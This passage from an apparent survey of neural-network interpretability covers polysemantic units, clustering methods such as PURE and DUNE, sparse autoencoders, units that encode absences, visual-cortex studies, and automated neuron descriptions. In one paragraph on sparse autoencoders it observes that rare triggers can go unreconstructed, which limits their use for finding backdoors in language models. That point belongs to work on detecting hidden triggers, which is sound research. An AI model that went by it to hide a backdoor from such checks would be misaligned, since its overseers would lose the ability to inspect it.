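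Unit 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes. Its ordinary visualisation was hard to interpret, but visualising the two directions gave round shapes with an apple's stem cavity for one and large green areas like playing fields for the other. Eight people took a test on directions from the first eight units. They always picked out the image that didn't belong, and they agreed with 97% of the proposed labels.

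The same unit also shows how clustering can lose a rare response. Three of the unit's 100 images featured a net-like pattern. The algorithm placed them in a third group, then deleted that group because it had fewer than five images. The 100 images were less than 0.1% of the roughly 130,000 in the dataset, so weaker responses could not form a group.

Clustering by the whole layer's activations can also mix in irrelevant content. One unit in ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its images also contain aeroplanes or boats, which affect the rest of the layer. PURE therefore groups images by the circuit that activated the unit. For each of the 100 most activating images, it calculates how much every unit i in the previous layer contributed to the chosen unit k:

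contribution of i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i

An earlier unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by how much the chosen unit's activation changes with it. An image of a cat would have large contributions from units for eyes and fur, and an image of a car from units for wheels and metal. K-means then separates the two patterns.

Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on three ResNet classifiers, measuring image similarity with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. PURE's groups were more distinct than those from clustering by activation, for every number of groups from two to five. In one unit, PURE separated printed letters from orcas. But the user must choose the number of groups, and two were too few for a unit that seemed to have three meanings. The windmill example also shows that a split can score well under CLIP even when the unit has only one function.

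Estimates of how many units are polysemantic depend on how researchers decide whether two concepts are distinct. Dreyer and colleagues found a few hundred clear cases among the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, while O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the units they analysed. One unit in the latter study responded to underwater scenes in general and to scuba divers, and it counted as having one concept or two depending on a distance threshold set by the user.

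Gupta and Kumar's index, an attempt at a more objective measure, gave higher scores to later layers of ResNet-50. However, one of its three components tests for real clusters by comparing the data with rotated copies. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so this comparison cannot distinguish real clusters from chance.

### DUNE: splitting a unit without changing the network

PURE assigns images to groups but leaves the unit intact. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) replaces the unit with several subunits whose outputs add up exactly to the original pre-activation. Like PURE, it clusters contributions from the previous layer, but it chooses the number of clusters automatically. If an earlier unit contributes mainly to one cluster, its weight goes to that cluster's subunit; otherwise, all subunits share the weight equally.

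Suppose a unit has weights of 2 from an eye detector, 1 from a chrome detector and 3 from an edge detector. The cat subunit might receive weights of 2, 0 and 1.5, and the car subunit 0, 1 and 1.5. A patch with activations of 3 for eyes, 0 for chrome and 1 for edges gives 7.5 in the cat subunit and 1.5 in the car subunit, which add up to 9, the same as before the split.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, a vision transformer. The coherence score in the table measures how similar the images that most activate a feature are to each other. The description score measures how well a single concept predicts a feature's activation over the whole dataset, including weak activations. Accuracy is the network's accuracy after its original activations are replaced with each method's reconstruction.

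| Method | Coherence score | Description score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

DUNE leads by only about one point in the description score, but no autoencoder in the comparison matched it on all three measures. Its subunits were also fairly stable, with an average similarity of 91.7% between runs on the same data. As a practical test, the team tried to remove a chosen object from the output of an image-captioning model by suppressing the subunits linked to it. At several removal rates, this preserved more of the caption's other objects than suppressing autoencoder features did.

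### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering and DUNE start from one unit, whereas a sparse autoencoder looks for directions across a whole layer. Its encoder turns the layer's activations h into a longer list of feature activations z, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from them. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the sizes of the feature activations, so a larger λ favours explanations with fewer active features. Some newer versions instead allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once.

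In the example with two units, a car produces activations of (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder with directions for a cat, a dog and a car could reconstruct this as one car, with a penalty of 1λ, or as 0.6 of a cat and 0.8 of a dog, with a penalty of 1.4λ. The correct reconstruction therefore has the lower penalty. But a cat and a dog together produce (1, 1), and here the correct reconstruction has a penalty of 2λ, while 1.25 cars and 0.25 cats give the same activations with a penalty of 1.5λ. The objective therefore favours a reconstruction that includes a car, even though the input contains none.

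In InceptionV1, Gorton found that a unit that detects boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to later layers but covered only one branch of the layer that contains 4e:55.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists several common faults in autoencoders. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of features may almost never activate. Other features are duplicates. Features can also split as the autoencoder grows. A feature for the word "bank" might usefully split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, or less usefully into detectors for particular words.

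Results also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single feature in the other run. Only 30% of features were shared for the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of the unshared features were interpretable, so a single run probably misses some meaningful ones. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results.

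The features that activated least often were the least likely to recur, which is a particular problem when looking for rare behaviour. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable features individually have little effect on reconstruction or prediction, and that groups of them span similar sets of directions in different runs even though the individual features differ. However, a feature that matters only on very rare inputs would also have little effect on average, so a weak average effect does not show that a feature is harmless.

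### Can a cleaner feature hide responses of its own?

Splitting a polysemantic unit into features may leave the same problem in the features. Researchers usually name features by looking at their most activating examples, which can miss a weak or rare response just as they do for units. Gorton reduced this risk by sampling images from ten bands of each feature's activation. The features are also not necessarily the simplest parts, since Paulo and Belrose note that a second autoencoder can break features down into more specific ones.

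DUNE guarantees that nothing is lost from the total when a unit is split, but it doesn't guarantee that each subunit has one function. Suppose the original unit also has a positive weight from a detector for yellow squares, and no yellow squares appear among the images used for clustering. No cluster then dominates this weight, so the cat and car subunits each receive half of it. Both subunits would respond to yellow squares, even though each would appear to have one function when tested on ordinary photographs.

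Sparse autoencoders can introduce conditional behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. The general feature then has an exception that its label does not suggest. Their survey recommends testing features by intervention, for example by removing a feature and checking whether the related behaviour disappears. Such tests can expose a wrong label, but only on the inputs tested.

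An autoencoder may also leave out a rare response. If a trigger adds a direction with a squared length of 100 to the activations on one patch in a million, ignoring it raises the average reconstruction error by only 0.0001. Ignoring a common feature with a squared length of 1 on one patch in 100 would raise the error by 100 times as much, so training favours the common feature. If the trigger never occurs in the training data, ignoring it doesn't raise the training error at all, which also limits the use of sparse autoencoders for finding backdoors in language models.

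## Units that respond when something is absent

Cats and cars both raise the activation of unit 4e:55, but something can also lower a unit's activation, so that the unit responds fully only when that thing is absent. Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence, and they know of no earlier systematic study of how image classifiers use it.

### What counts as an encoded absence

Let x be an image, and let C be 1 if a certain concept is present in it and 0 if not. A concept here is any family of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way, such as pictures of dog snouts. A unit encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of x, if

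f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0)

A unit encodes the absence of a concept when adding that concept to an otherwise unchanged image lowers the unit's activation. The concept merely being missing from the images that activate the unit is not enough. For example, a cat detector may never respond to photographs of aeroplanes, but it doesn't encode their absence if adding an aeroplane beside the cat leaves its activation unchanged.

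The simplest unit that responds to a concept's absence has a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept. It also needs positive input, from another concept or a constant, to keep it active when the concept is missing. Curve detector 3b:379 fits this pattern, since curves in its preferred orientation excite it and opposing curves push its pre-activation far below zero.

### A unit that fires on A unless B is present

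Let a and b be the amounts of two patterns, A and B, each between 0 and 1. The unit's pre-activation z and activation f are

z = 10a − 12b, f = ReLU(z)

| Input | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pattern | 0 | 0 |
| A only (the maximum) | 10 | 10 |
| B only (the minimum) | −12 | 0 |
| A and B | −2 | 0 |

The gradient with respect to b is −12, so maximisation removes B. As with the suppressing pattern c earlier, the finished image looks the same as it would if the unit ignored B. Rewarding differences between several images is unlikely to help, because including B lowers the activation more than including an unrelated pattern would.

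The first remedy Hesse and colleagues propose is to minimise the pre-activation, which produces an image of B. Minimising the activation would not work, because the activation is zero for three of the four inputs in the table. *Feature Visualization* (2017) already included images made by minimisation, but Hesse and colleagues argue that earlier work treated them as a technical variant and not as a way to find absences.

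The most direct way to test how B interacts with A, which the minimum does not show, is to compare two inputs that differ only in B. A alone gives an activation of 10, and A with B gives 0. This is the comparison in the definition, but a researcher has to know about B before making it, and can use the minimum to identify B as a candidate.

### Attribution on images of other classes

The second remedy also uses attribution, but to parts of the input instead of earlier units. In the toy unit, A contributes 10a and B contributes −12b. If an image contains only A, attribution assigns 10 to A and nothing to B. The −12 appears only if the image contains B.

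Researchers usually compute attribution for a class on images of that class. These images rarely contain the concepts whose absence counts as evidence for the class, so Hesse and colleagues also compute attribution on images of other classes. They call this non-target attribution. For example, they might ask which parts of a photograph of a Sussex spaniel lower the score for "Irish setter".

Attribution is noisy, so a negative value does not prove that the network encodes an absence. Calculating attribution for every class on every image takes a lot of compute. It takes less to find the patches that activate a unit least and calculate attribution only on the images they came from. In the ResNet-50 classifier, this gave an average negative attribution of 178, compared with 112 for random images.

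### Two small networks with known answers

Hesse and colleagues first built a network by hand to imitate motion-sensitive neurons in fruit flies. These neurons respond to rightward motion and are inhibited by leftward motion. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions, so the inhibition helps distinguish it from simple rightward motion. One of the network's outputs subtracts leftward from rightward motion. The most activating input and ordinary attribution showed only the rightward motion, while the least activating input and non-target attribution showed the leftward motion.

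They then trained a small network on 20,000 images, each with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels on a black background. Half the images also had one green pixel, and the network was trained to detect whether it was present. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a unit that detects red and blue and a negative weight from one that detects green. This output's most activating patch showed the red and blue pixels, which are irrelevant to the right answer, and its least activating patch showed the green one. The other output also learned to encode the absence of red, although this doesn't help to tell the classes apart.

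### How common encoded absences are in ImageNet classifiers

For standard classifiers, Hesse and colleagues searched real photographs for the least activating patches instead of synthesising them. Their results support looking at the negative end of a unit's range, but don't test whether optimised images show it well.

Researchers took the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in a network's last convolutional layer and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph. The table gives the mean activation across channels.

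| Patch pasted in | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches had a much larger effect than random ones. In earlier layers of ResNet-50, the effect was strong in the first group of layers and weaker in the middle two. An older method describes units with logical formulas, some of which include "not". Pasting in the concept that follows "not" lowered the activation no more than a random patch did. The "not" means only that the concept and the unit's activation do not overlap in the images, which does not show that the concept lowers the activation.

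The drop was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in a vision transformer. The definition sets no minimum size for the effect, and almost any unit with negative weights will have some input that lowers its pre-activation, so these high shares are not very surprising. The measurement may also overstate the suppression, because the team averaged pre-activations over all positions in the image. A strongly negative value at the pasted patch lowers that average even if the response to the rest of the photograph stays the same.

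The team also tested whether suppression changes the network's predictions. For each correctly classified photograph, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the border. The predicted class changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But the patches often contain parts of other objects, which are evidence for other classes. When the team allowed the patches only to lower activations, the class changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression through a single channel therefore has a modest effect, though the combined effect of many channels could be larger.

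The clearest use the team found was telling similar classes apart. For example, one channel that is important for recognising border collies has low activation on patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed. The evidence is only illustrative, because the team hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches to make each picture clearer. The full sets of eight showed several different concepts.

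### A bias that ordinary debiasing left in place

In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to use the patches as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues reproduced this problem under controlled conditions by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one.

A common fix adds a penalty during training whenever attribution for the "benign" output falls on the patch, which discourages the network from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. However, attribution for the "malignant" output showed that the patch still lowered that score. The network was still using the shortcut, by treating the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer. The team therefore added a second penalty for the "malignant" output.

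| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on "benign" output | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both outputs | 74% | 88% | 43% |

Networks trained with both penalties correctly classified 81% of images without patches, averaged over five training runs, the same as a network trained on unbiased data. With only the first penalty, the average was 77%, which would have made the problem look mostly solved.

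With both penalties, the network still misclassified 57% of malignant lesions with a patch, so some of the bias remained. The method also requires knowing about the bias beforehand, because the penalties use the location of each patch and the team chose the penalty strength by testing on unbiased images.

### Most and least exciting images in visual cortex

Neuroscientists have also tended to describe a visual neuron by the stimulus it prefers. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied the images that excite each neuron least as well as those that excite it most. They showed photographs to macaques and recorded neurons in V1, the first stage of visual cortex, and V4, an intermediate stage that responds to shapes, colours and textures. For each neuron, they trained a network, called a digital twin,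 to predict its responses. They then used the twins to synthesise such images and to find natural ones among 1.2 million photographs.

A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a neuron that is nearly silent most of the time can show little suppression. The team therefore studied least exciting images only in neurons with less skewed responses, which tend to have a higher baseline firing rate. Artificial units do not have this limit if researchers use the pre-activation, which can be negative.

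In these neurons, the least exciting photographs resembled one another about as much as the most exciting ones did. By contrast, when the team simulated a textbook "complex cell", which responds to an edge at any position within a small region, its least exciting images had nothing in common. The least exciting images for a simulated "simple cell" showed its preferred pattern with light and dark shifted. Those for real V1 neurons differed from the preferred images in several ways at once, including orientation and texture.

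The least exciting image also helped to predict responses to other photographs. For V4 neurons with a raised baseline, similarity to the most and least exciting images explained 23% of the variation in the twins' responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced both. Replacing only the least exciting image made predictions worse for these neurons but made little difference for nearly silent ones.

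In the published reviews of *Dual-feature selectivity*, one reviewer pointed out that earlier studies had already found suppression tuned to complex images, and asked what the newly reported dimensions of suppression are. The team included only about half of the recorded V4 neurons because the twins did not predict the rest well enough.

*A Tale of Two Tails* (Gondur, Stan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from live recordings. The team used its models to choose images from a pool of 500,000, then showed them to the monkeys in a later session. The typical response to a neuron's predicted least exciting images was lower than its response to about 94% of random photographs. It was also lower than the response to a blank grey screen, so these images suppressed the neuron's activity.

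The researchers then trained new networks to imitate the V4 models from a limited number of images. With fewer than 5,000 images, a mixture of the most and least activating ones worked better than a random selection, while either kind alone worked worse. The mixture also helped for units in ResNet-50, including units whose output is zero for most images. The researchers suggest that a network trained only on the images that most activate a dog detector may learn small differences between breeds instead of learning that the unit does not respond to cats and aeroplanes. People who predicted the V4 models' responses also did best with both kinds of image, but for ResNet-50 units the least activating images helped little.

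The second image can often be described in words. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, had a language model describe what each neuron's 15 least exciting photographs shared, and then generated new images from the description. For 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested, the predicted response to the best new image was in the lowest 5% of responses to photographs, compared with 13.3% for random images. The descriptions worked less well in V1, where the figures were 56.6% and 23.5%.

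A neuron's preferred image reveals little about what suppresses it. Gondur and colleagues found that two V4 neurons that preferred similar features were usually suppressed by different ones. In Hesse and colleagues' examples from classifiers, the suppressing concepts came from closely related classes, perhaps because a classifier has to separate similar categories.

### What minimisation still misses

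Minimisation is a search by gradient, so it can fail in the same ways as maximisation. Suppose B suppresses the toy unit only when A is also present:

z = 10a − 12 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

After the final ReLU, this unit gives the same activation as the earlier one for all four inputs in the table, but B alone now has a pre-activation of 0 instead of −12. If a and b both start at 0.2, the inner ReLU outputs 0, so b has no gradient. The search lowers a to 0 and stops without adding B. The true minimum is −2 and contains both patterns, but the search reaches it only from starting images where a and b add up to more than 1. Comparing the unit's response to A alone with its response to A and B together reveals the suppression immediately, provided someone already suspects B.

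Feature visualisation can also miss weaker effects. Suppose a pattern C inhibits the original unit with a weight of −5 and competes with B for the same part of the image. Minimisation fills that part with B, so C appears in neither the maximising nor the minimising image, even though adding C to A would halve the activation. Both images can also omit a pattern that weakly excites the unit, because its effect lies between the two extremes.

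*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes "Elsewhere" features in DINO, a family of vision transformers. These features are active on parts of an image outside an object, such as a rabbit, but only if the object is elsewhere in the image. The feature switches off if the rabbit is removed, and it is also off on patches that the rabbit covers. A single minimised image could show at most one of these two cases.

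## Language model neurons whose meaning depends on the text examined

Neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, seems to mean something different in each collection of text. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activate it most ask about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, they begin with a date and report an event. In novels, they describe someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same effect in many other neurons.

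BERT represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and the team treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, taken from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. For each randomly chosen neuron, they listed the ten sentences in one dataset that activated it most, and two annotators judged whether the ten had something in common. The annotators also judged the top sentences for random directions (random weighted combinations of all 768 numbers) and sets of ten randomly picked sentences. The annotators did not know which sets had been picked at random.

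| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| By a neuron's activation | 25 | 80% |
| By a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is little evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent that pattern. The samples are small, with only five to eight sets of top examples for neurons in each dataset.

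### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its 768-dimensional space. Each dataset occupies its own region, so a simple classifier can identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic, whatever the direction encodes.

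For example, suppose BERT represented each sentence with only two numbers, the first being the neuron's activation. In one dataset, song questions lie near (0.9, 5) and recipes near (0.3, 5). In another, dated events lie near (0.8, −5) and weather reports near (0.2, −5). The neuron's top examples are song questions in the first dataset and dated events in the second, but it might respond only to proper names, which both often contain.

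Annotators sometimes contributed to the illusion too. Individual annotators reported an average of 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

The team recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets, but merging them into one would not be enough. When the team compared a neuron's ten most activating sentences from each of two datasets, the activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than every top sentence from the other, so the top ten from the merged data would show only one of the two patterns.

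Some neurons do encode something consistent. The team split each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of word–neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four.

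### Why optimised text is less common than optimised images

Researchers have relied on dataset examples more for language models than for image classifiers because text is hard to optimise. A word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, cannot be changed by a small amount. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Gradient ascent can adjust those numbers smoothly, but the result usually matches no real token, and replacing it with the nearest real token can greatly reduce the activation. An early attempt to apply continuous optimisation to BERT failed.

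Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient only as a guide. It estimates how much the activation would change if a given token replaced one in the text. The program tries a sample of the most promising replacements, measures the real activations and keeps the best. Its objective is

f(t) − λ · H(t)

where f(t) is the neuron's activation on text t, H(t) is how surprising the text is to a language model, averaged over its tokens, and λ sets how much fluency counts. The program runs eight values of λ side by side, which gives texts ranging from fairly natural to gibberish.

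One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example". Optimising text to activate it showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example". Such inputs are rare or absent in ordinary text. At a typical level of fluency, the optimised texts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those from the strongest examples in 500 million tokens of real text.

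The neuron also responds to text that isn't about examples. Phrases about examples produced almost all activations above about 5, but many other texts produced activations up to 5, about half the highest value found. Optimising for maximum activation hides these weaker responses in text, as it does in images.

The search is also unreliable. Sixty runs from different random starts reached maximum activations ranging from 2.4 to 10.2. Thompson and colleagues searched for reasonably fluent texts that matched random directions inside the model, and found that scanning 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better than optimisation.

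*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) reduces the problem of poor starting points by growing several separate groups of texts from likely word sequences before swapping tokens. This method reached higher activations than three earlier methods on sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. *ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for this kind of search that emphasises fluent text. Without fluency constraints, optimised texts can be as unnatural as optimised images. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that such texts consist mostly of rarer punctuation and nouns, and that they produce activations clearly different from those of natural text.

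### Descriptions written by another language model

People cannot read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore automated the work at OpenAI, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL:

1. Run many texts through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on each token.
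2. Show GPT-4 some of the most activating texts and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give GPT-4 only this description and ask it to predict the neuron's activations on other texts.
4. Score the description by the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on the method, reports that each description is based on the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that most activated the neuron, because these worked better than random texts. Scoring on random texts alone is a problem because most neurons are rarely active, so the method's developers also reported scores on a mixture of top and random texts. A stricter test replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes, but this takes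 more computation.

OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The company warned that even a high-scoring description could fail on unusual text, because it describes a correlation, not the mechanism behind it.

### A description that fits only the strongest activations

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 1,000 texts. Its ten strongest activations, which average 8, are on the only ten texts that contain "for example". The other 90 activations average 2. Of these, 60 are on texts with numbered lists and 30 are on assorted other texts. The neuron is inactive on another 15 texts with numbered lists.

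Precision is the share of texts fitting a description that also activate the neuron. Recall is the share of texts activating the neuron that also fit the description.

| Description | Texts that fit | Precision | Recall | Recall on the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "For example" | 10 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| "For example" or numbered lists | 85 | 82% | 70% | 100% |
| Any text | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

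The first description is right about every strong activation but misses 90% of the texts that activate the neuron. Checking only the ten strongest activations cannot distinguish it from the other two descriptions, including the useless "any text". Adding five random texts may not help, because there is a 62% chance that none of them is among the 90 texts that activate the neuron more weakly.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They generated sentences that fit each description and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded in a sentence about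 Philadelphia. The test counts any activation above zero, so recall treats weak responses the same as strong ones. But the low precision shows that the descriptions predicted many activations that did not occur.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as responding to years, they could give the model "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value for a different year, and see whether the answer changed accordingly. They found little or no effect. This does not prove the descriptions wrong, since the model may spread the same information over many neurons.

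The choice of score can hide these errors. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) took correct concept labels and either removed half of them or added many wrong ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scores passed, including correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. But correlation failed when they calculated it on a mixture of random inputs and the inputs that activated the neuron most.

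The AUC measure also failed. AUC is the probability that an input that fits the description activates the neuron more than one that does not. In the case above, the description "for example" has a recall of only 10% but a perfect AUC, because each of the ten texts that fit it activates the neuron more than any other text does.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

One remedy is to fit a description to the whole activation range. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit in an image classifier as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. The formula for the unit that responds to snow scenes and, more weakly, to dogs begins:

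2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled

Each concept stands for the probability that the image contains it. If an image has a 90% chance of showing skis and a 10% chance of showing a snowmobile, these two terms add 2.62 to the predicted activation. In the ResNet-50 classifier, predictions from such formulas had an average correlation of 0.38 with real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method.

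However, most of the units' behaviour remained unexplained. Replacing a unit's activations with the predicted ones gave an average score of 0.07, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activation range and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. Another language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions covered quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

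On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions from Bills and colleagues. Much of this gain may come from having five attempts, since the average over all five was only 0.65. In a control that used descriptions of unrelated neurons, the best of five still reached 0.65. The gap between this control and PRISM's 0.85 is therefore better evidence that PRISM's descriptions contain real information about the neuron. But AUC gives little information about recall, and the analysis excludes responses below the top 1%.

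*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary between neurons. A language model drafts broad descriptions from strongly activating texts and splits them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and the language model then revises one description per group up to five times, using its correlation with real activations as feedback. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and about two in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revised descriptions had correlations 0.05 to 0.10 higher than unrevised ones in all 12 layers tested. This result shows that feedback helps but does not compare NeuronScope with other methods.

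A worked example suggests that these counts should be interpreted cautiously. Liu and colleagues' final list for one Llama neuron has six entries, but all are about computer code, such as comment symbols and unfinished snippets, and could be counted as one broad meaning. An early draft also said that the neuron responds to words such as "calculate", but clustering removed this condition before it was tested against real activations. Clustering could remove a real secondary behaviour in the same way.

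New inputs can test whether a proposed meaning is correct. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for image classifiers with a method called SIEVE. They cluster the 20 images that most activate a unit, pick concepts for each cluster from a list, and use an image generator to make new pictures of each concept. A picture counts as a success if it activates the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one unit, 98% of the pictures of "curly dense coat" succeeded but 26% of those of "small round beards" did, although both concepts came from images that strongly activated the unit.

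In ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. The 86% excludes concepts with low success rates, so the average before they were discarded, 73%, is a fairer comparison. The test resembles precision because it measures whether a proposed concept activates the unit, so it cannot reveal concepts that nobody proposed. It also counts a weak but genuine response as a failure.

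### Do the strongest activations matter most?

Ji and colleagues defend their focus on strong activations by arguing that weak ones can be ambiguous. The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B fits this argument, as does the earlier finding that the weakest activations in an image classifier mostly match generic descriptions. Strong activations also tend to affect the output more. Oikarinen and Weng's measurements imply that the 0.2% of images that most strongly activate a ResNet-50 unit have about eight times as much effect per image as the average image.

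But the same measurements show that strong activations are too rare to account for most of the total effect. Images ranked between the top 10% and the top 50% contribute about 46% of it, more than the top 10% do, and the weaker half contributes about 23%. Ignoring the middle of the range therefore loses a lot of the effect, though ignoring the weakest activations may lose fairly little. These figures come from one image classifier and may not hold for language models.

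The defence also assumes that the dataset contains the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. The BERT experiments show how much the top examples depend on the dataset, and the Pythia searches found stronger activations than those in a large dataset.

The choice of example texts may matter less for sparse autoencoder features than for neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that features of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet were more specific than neurons, and that descriptions predicted their activations better. However, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) prepares examples for annotation by ranking texts by their highest activation and keeping up to 12 per feature. Within each text, it highlights only tokens whose activation is at least 60% of that text's maximum, so a second response below that threshold goes unmarked.

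## Experiments on whether people can predict a unit's response

Feature visualisations are made for people to look at, so researchers have tested what people can predict after seeing them. One group in Tübingen ran most of these experiments and asked participants to predict how units respond to photographs.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiments on whether people can predict the responses of units inside a network. On each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activates a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activates it very weakly. Nine example images that strongly activate the unit appeared on one side of the screen, and nine that weakly activate it appeared on the other. Participants picked the photograph they thought would activate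 the unit more, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

In one condition, all 18 examples are feature visualisations. The team made them by maximising or minimising the unit's activation with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. In another condition, the examples are ImageNet photographs. A unit's activation is averaged over all positions in the image.

The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with convolutional networks. Without any examples, they scored close to 50%. The second included 13 people without this expertise and varied the number of examples. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the main comparison online.

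| Experiment | Participants | Units | Correct after visualisations | Correct after photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 18 examples | 10 | 45 | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 18 examples | 23 | 80 | 72% | 91% |
| Second, one strongly activating example | 23 | 80 | 65% | 73% |
| Online, 18 examples | 260 | 9 | 65% | 84% |

People predicted units' responses better from photographs than from visualisations in every experiment, but how much better is uncertain. With 18 examples, the accuracy of people shown visualisations ranged from 65% to 82%, perhaps because the units and participants differed. Experts did no better than other people. Units that the researchers picked for their clear visualisations were only slightly easier to predict than random ones, so selective publication of attractive pictures probably matters little here.

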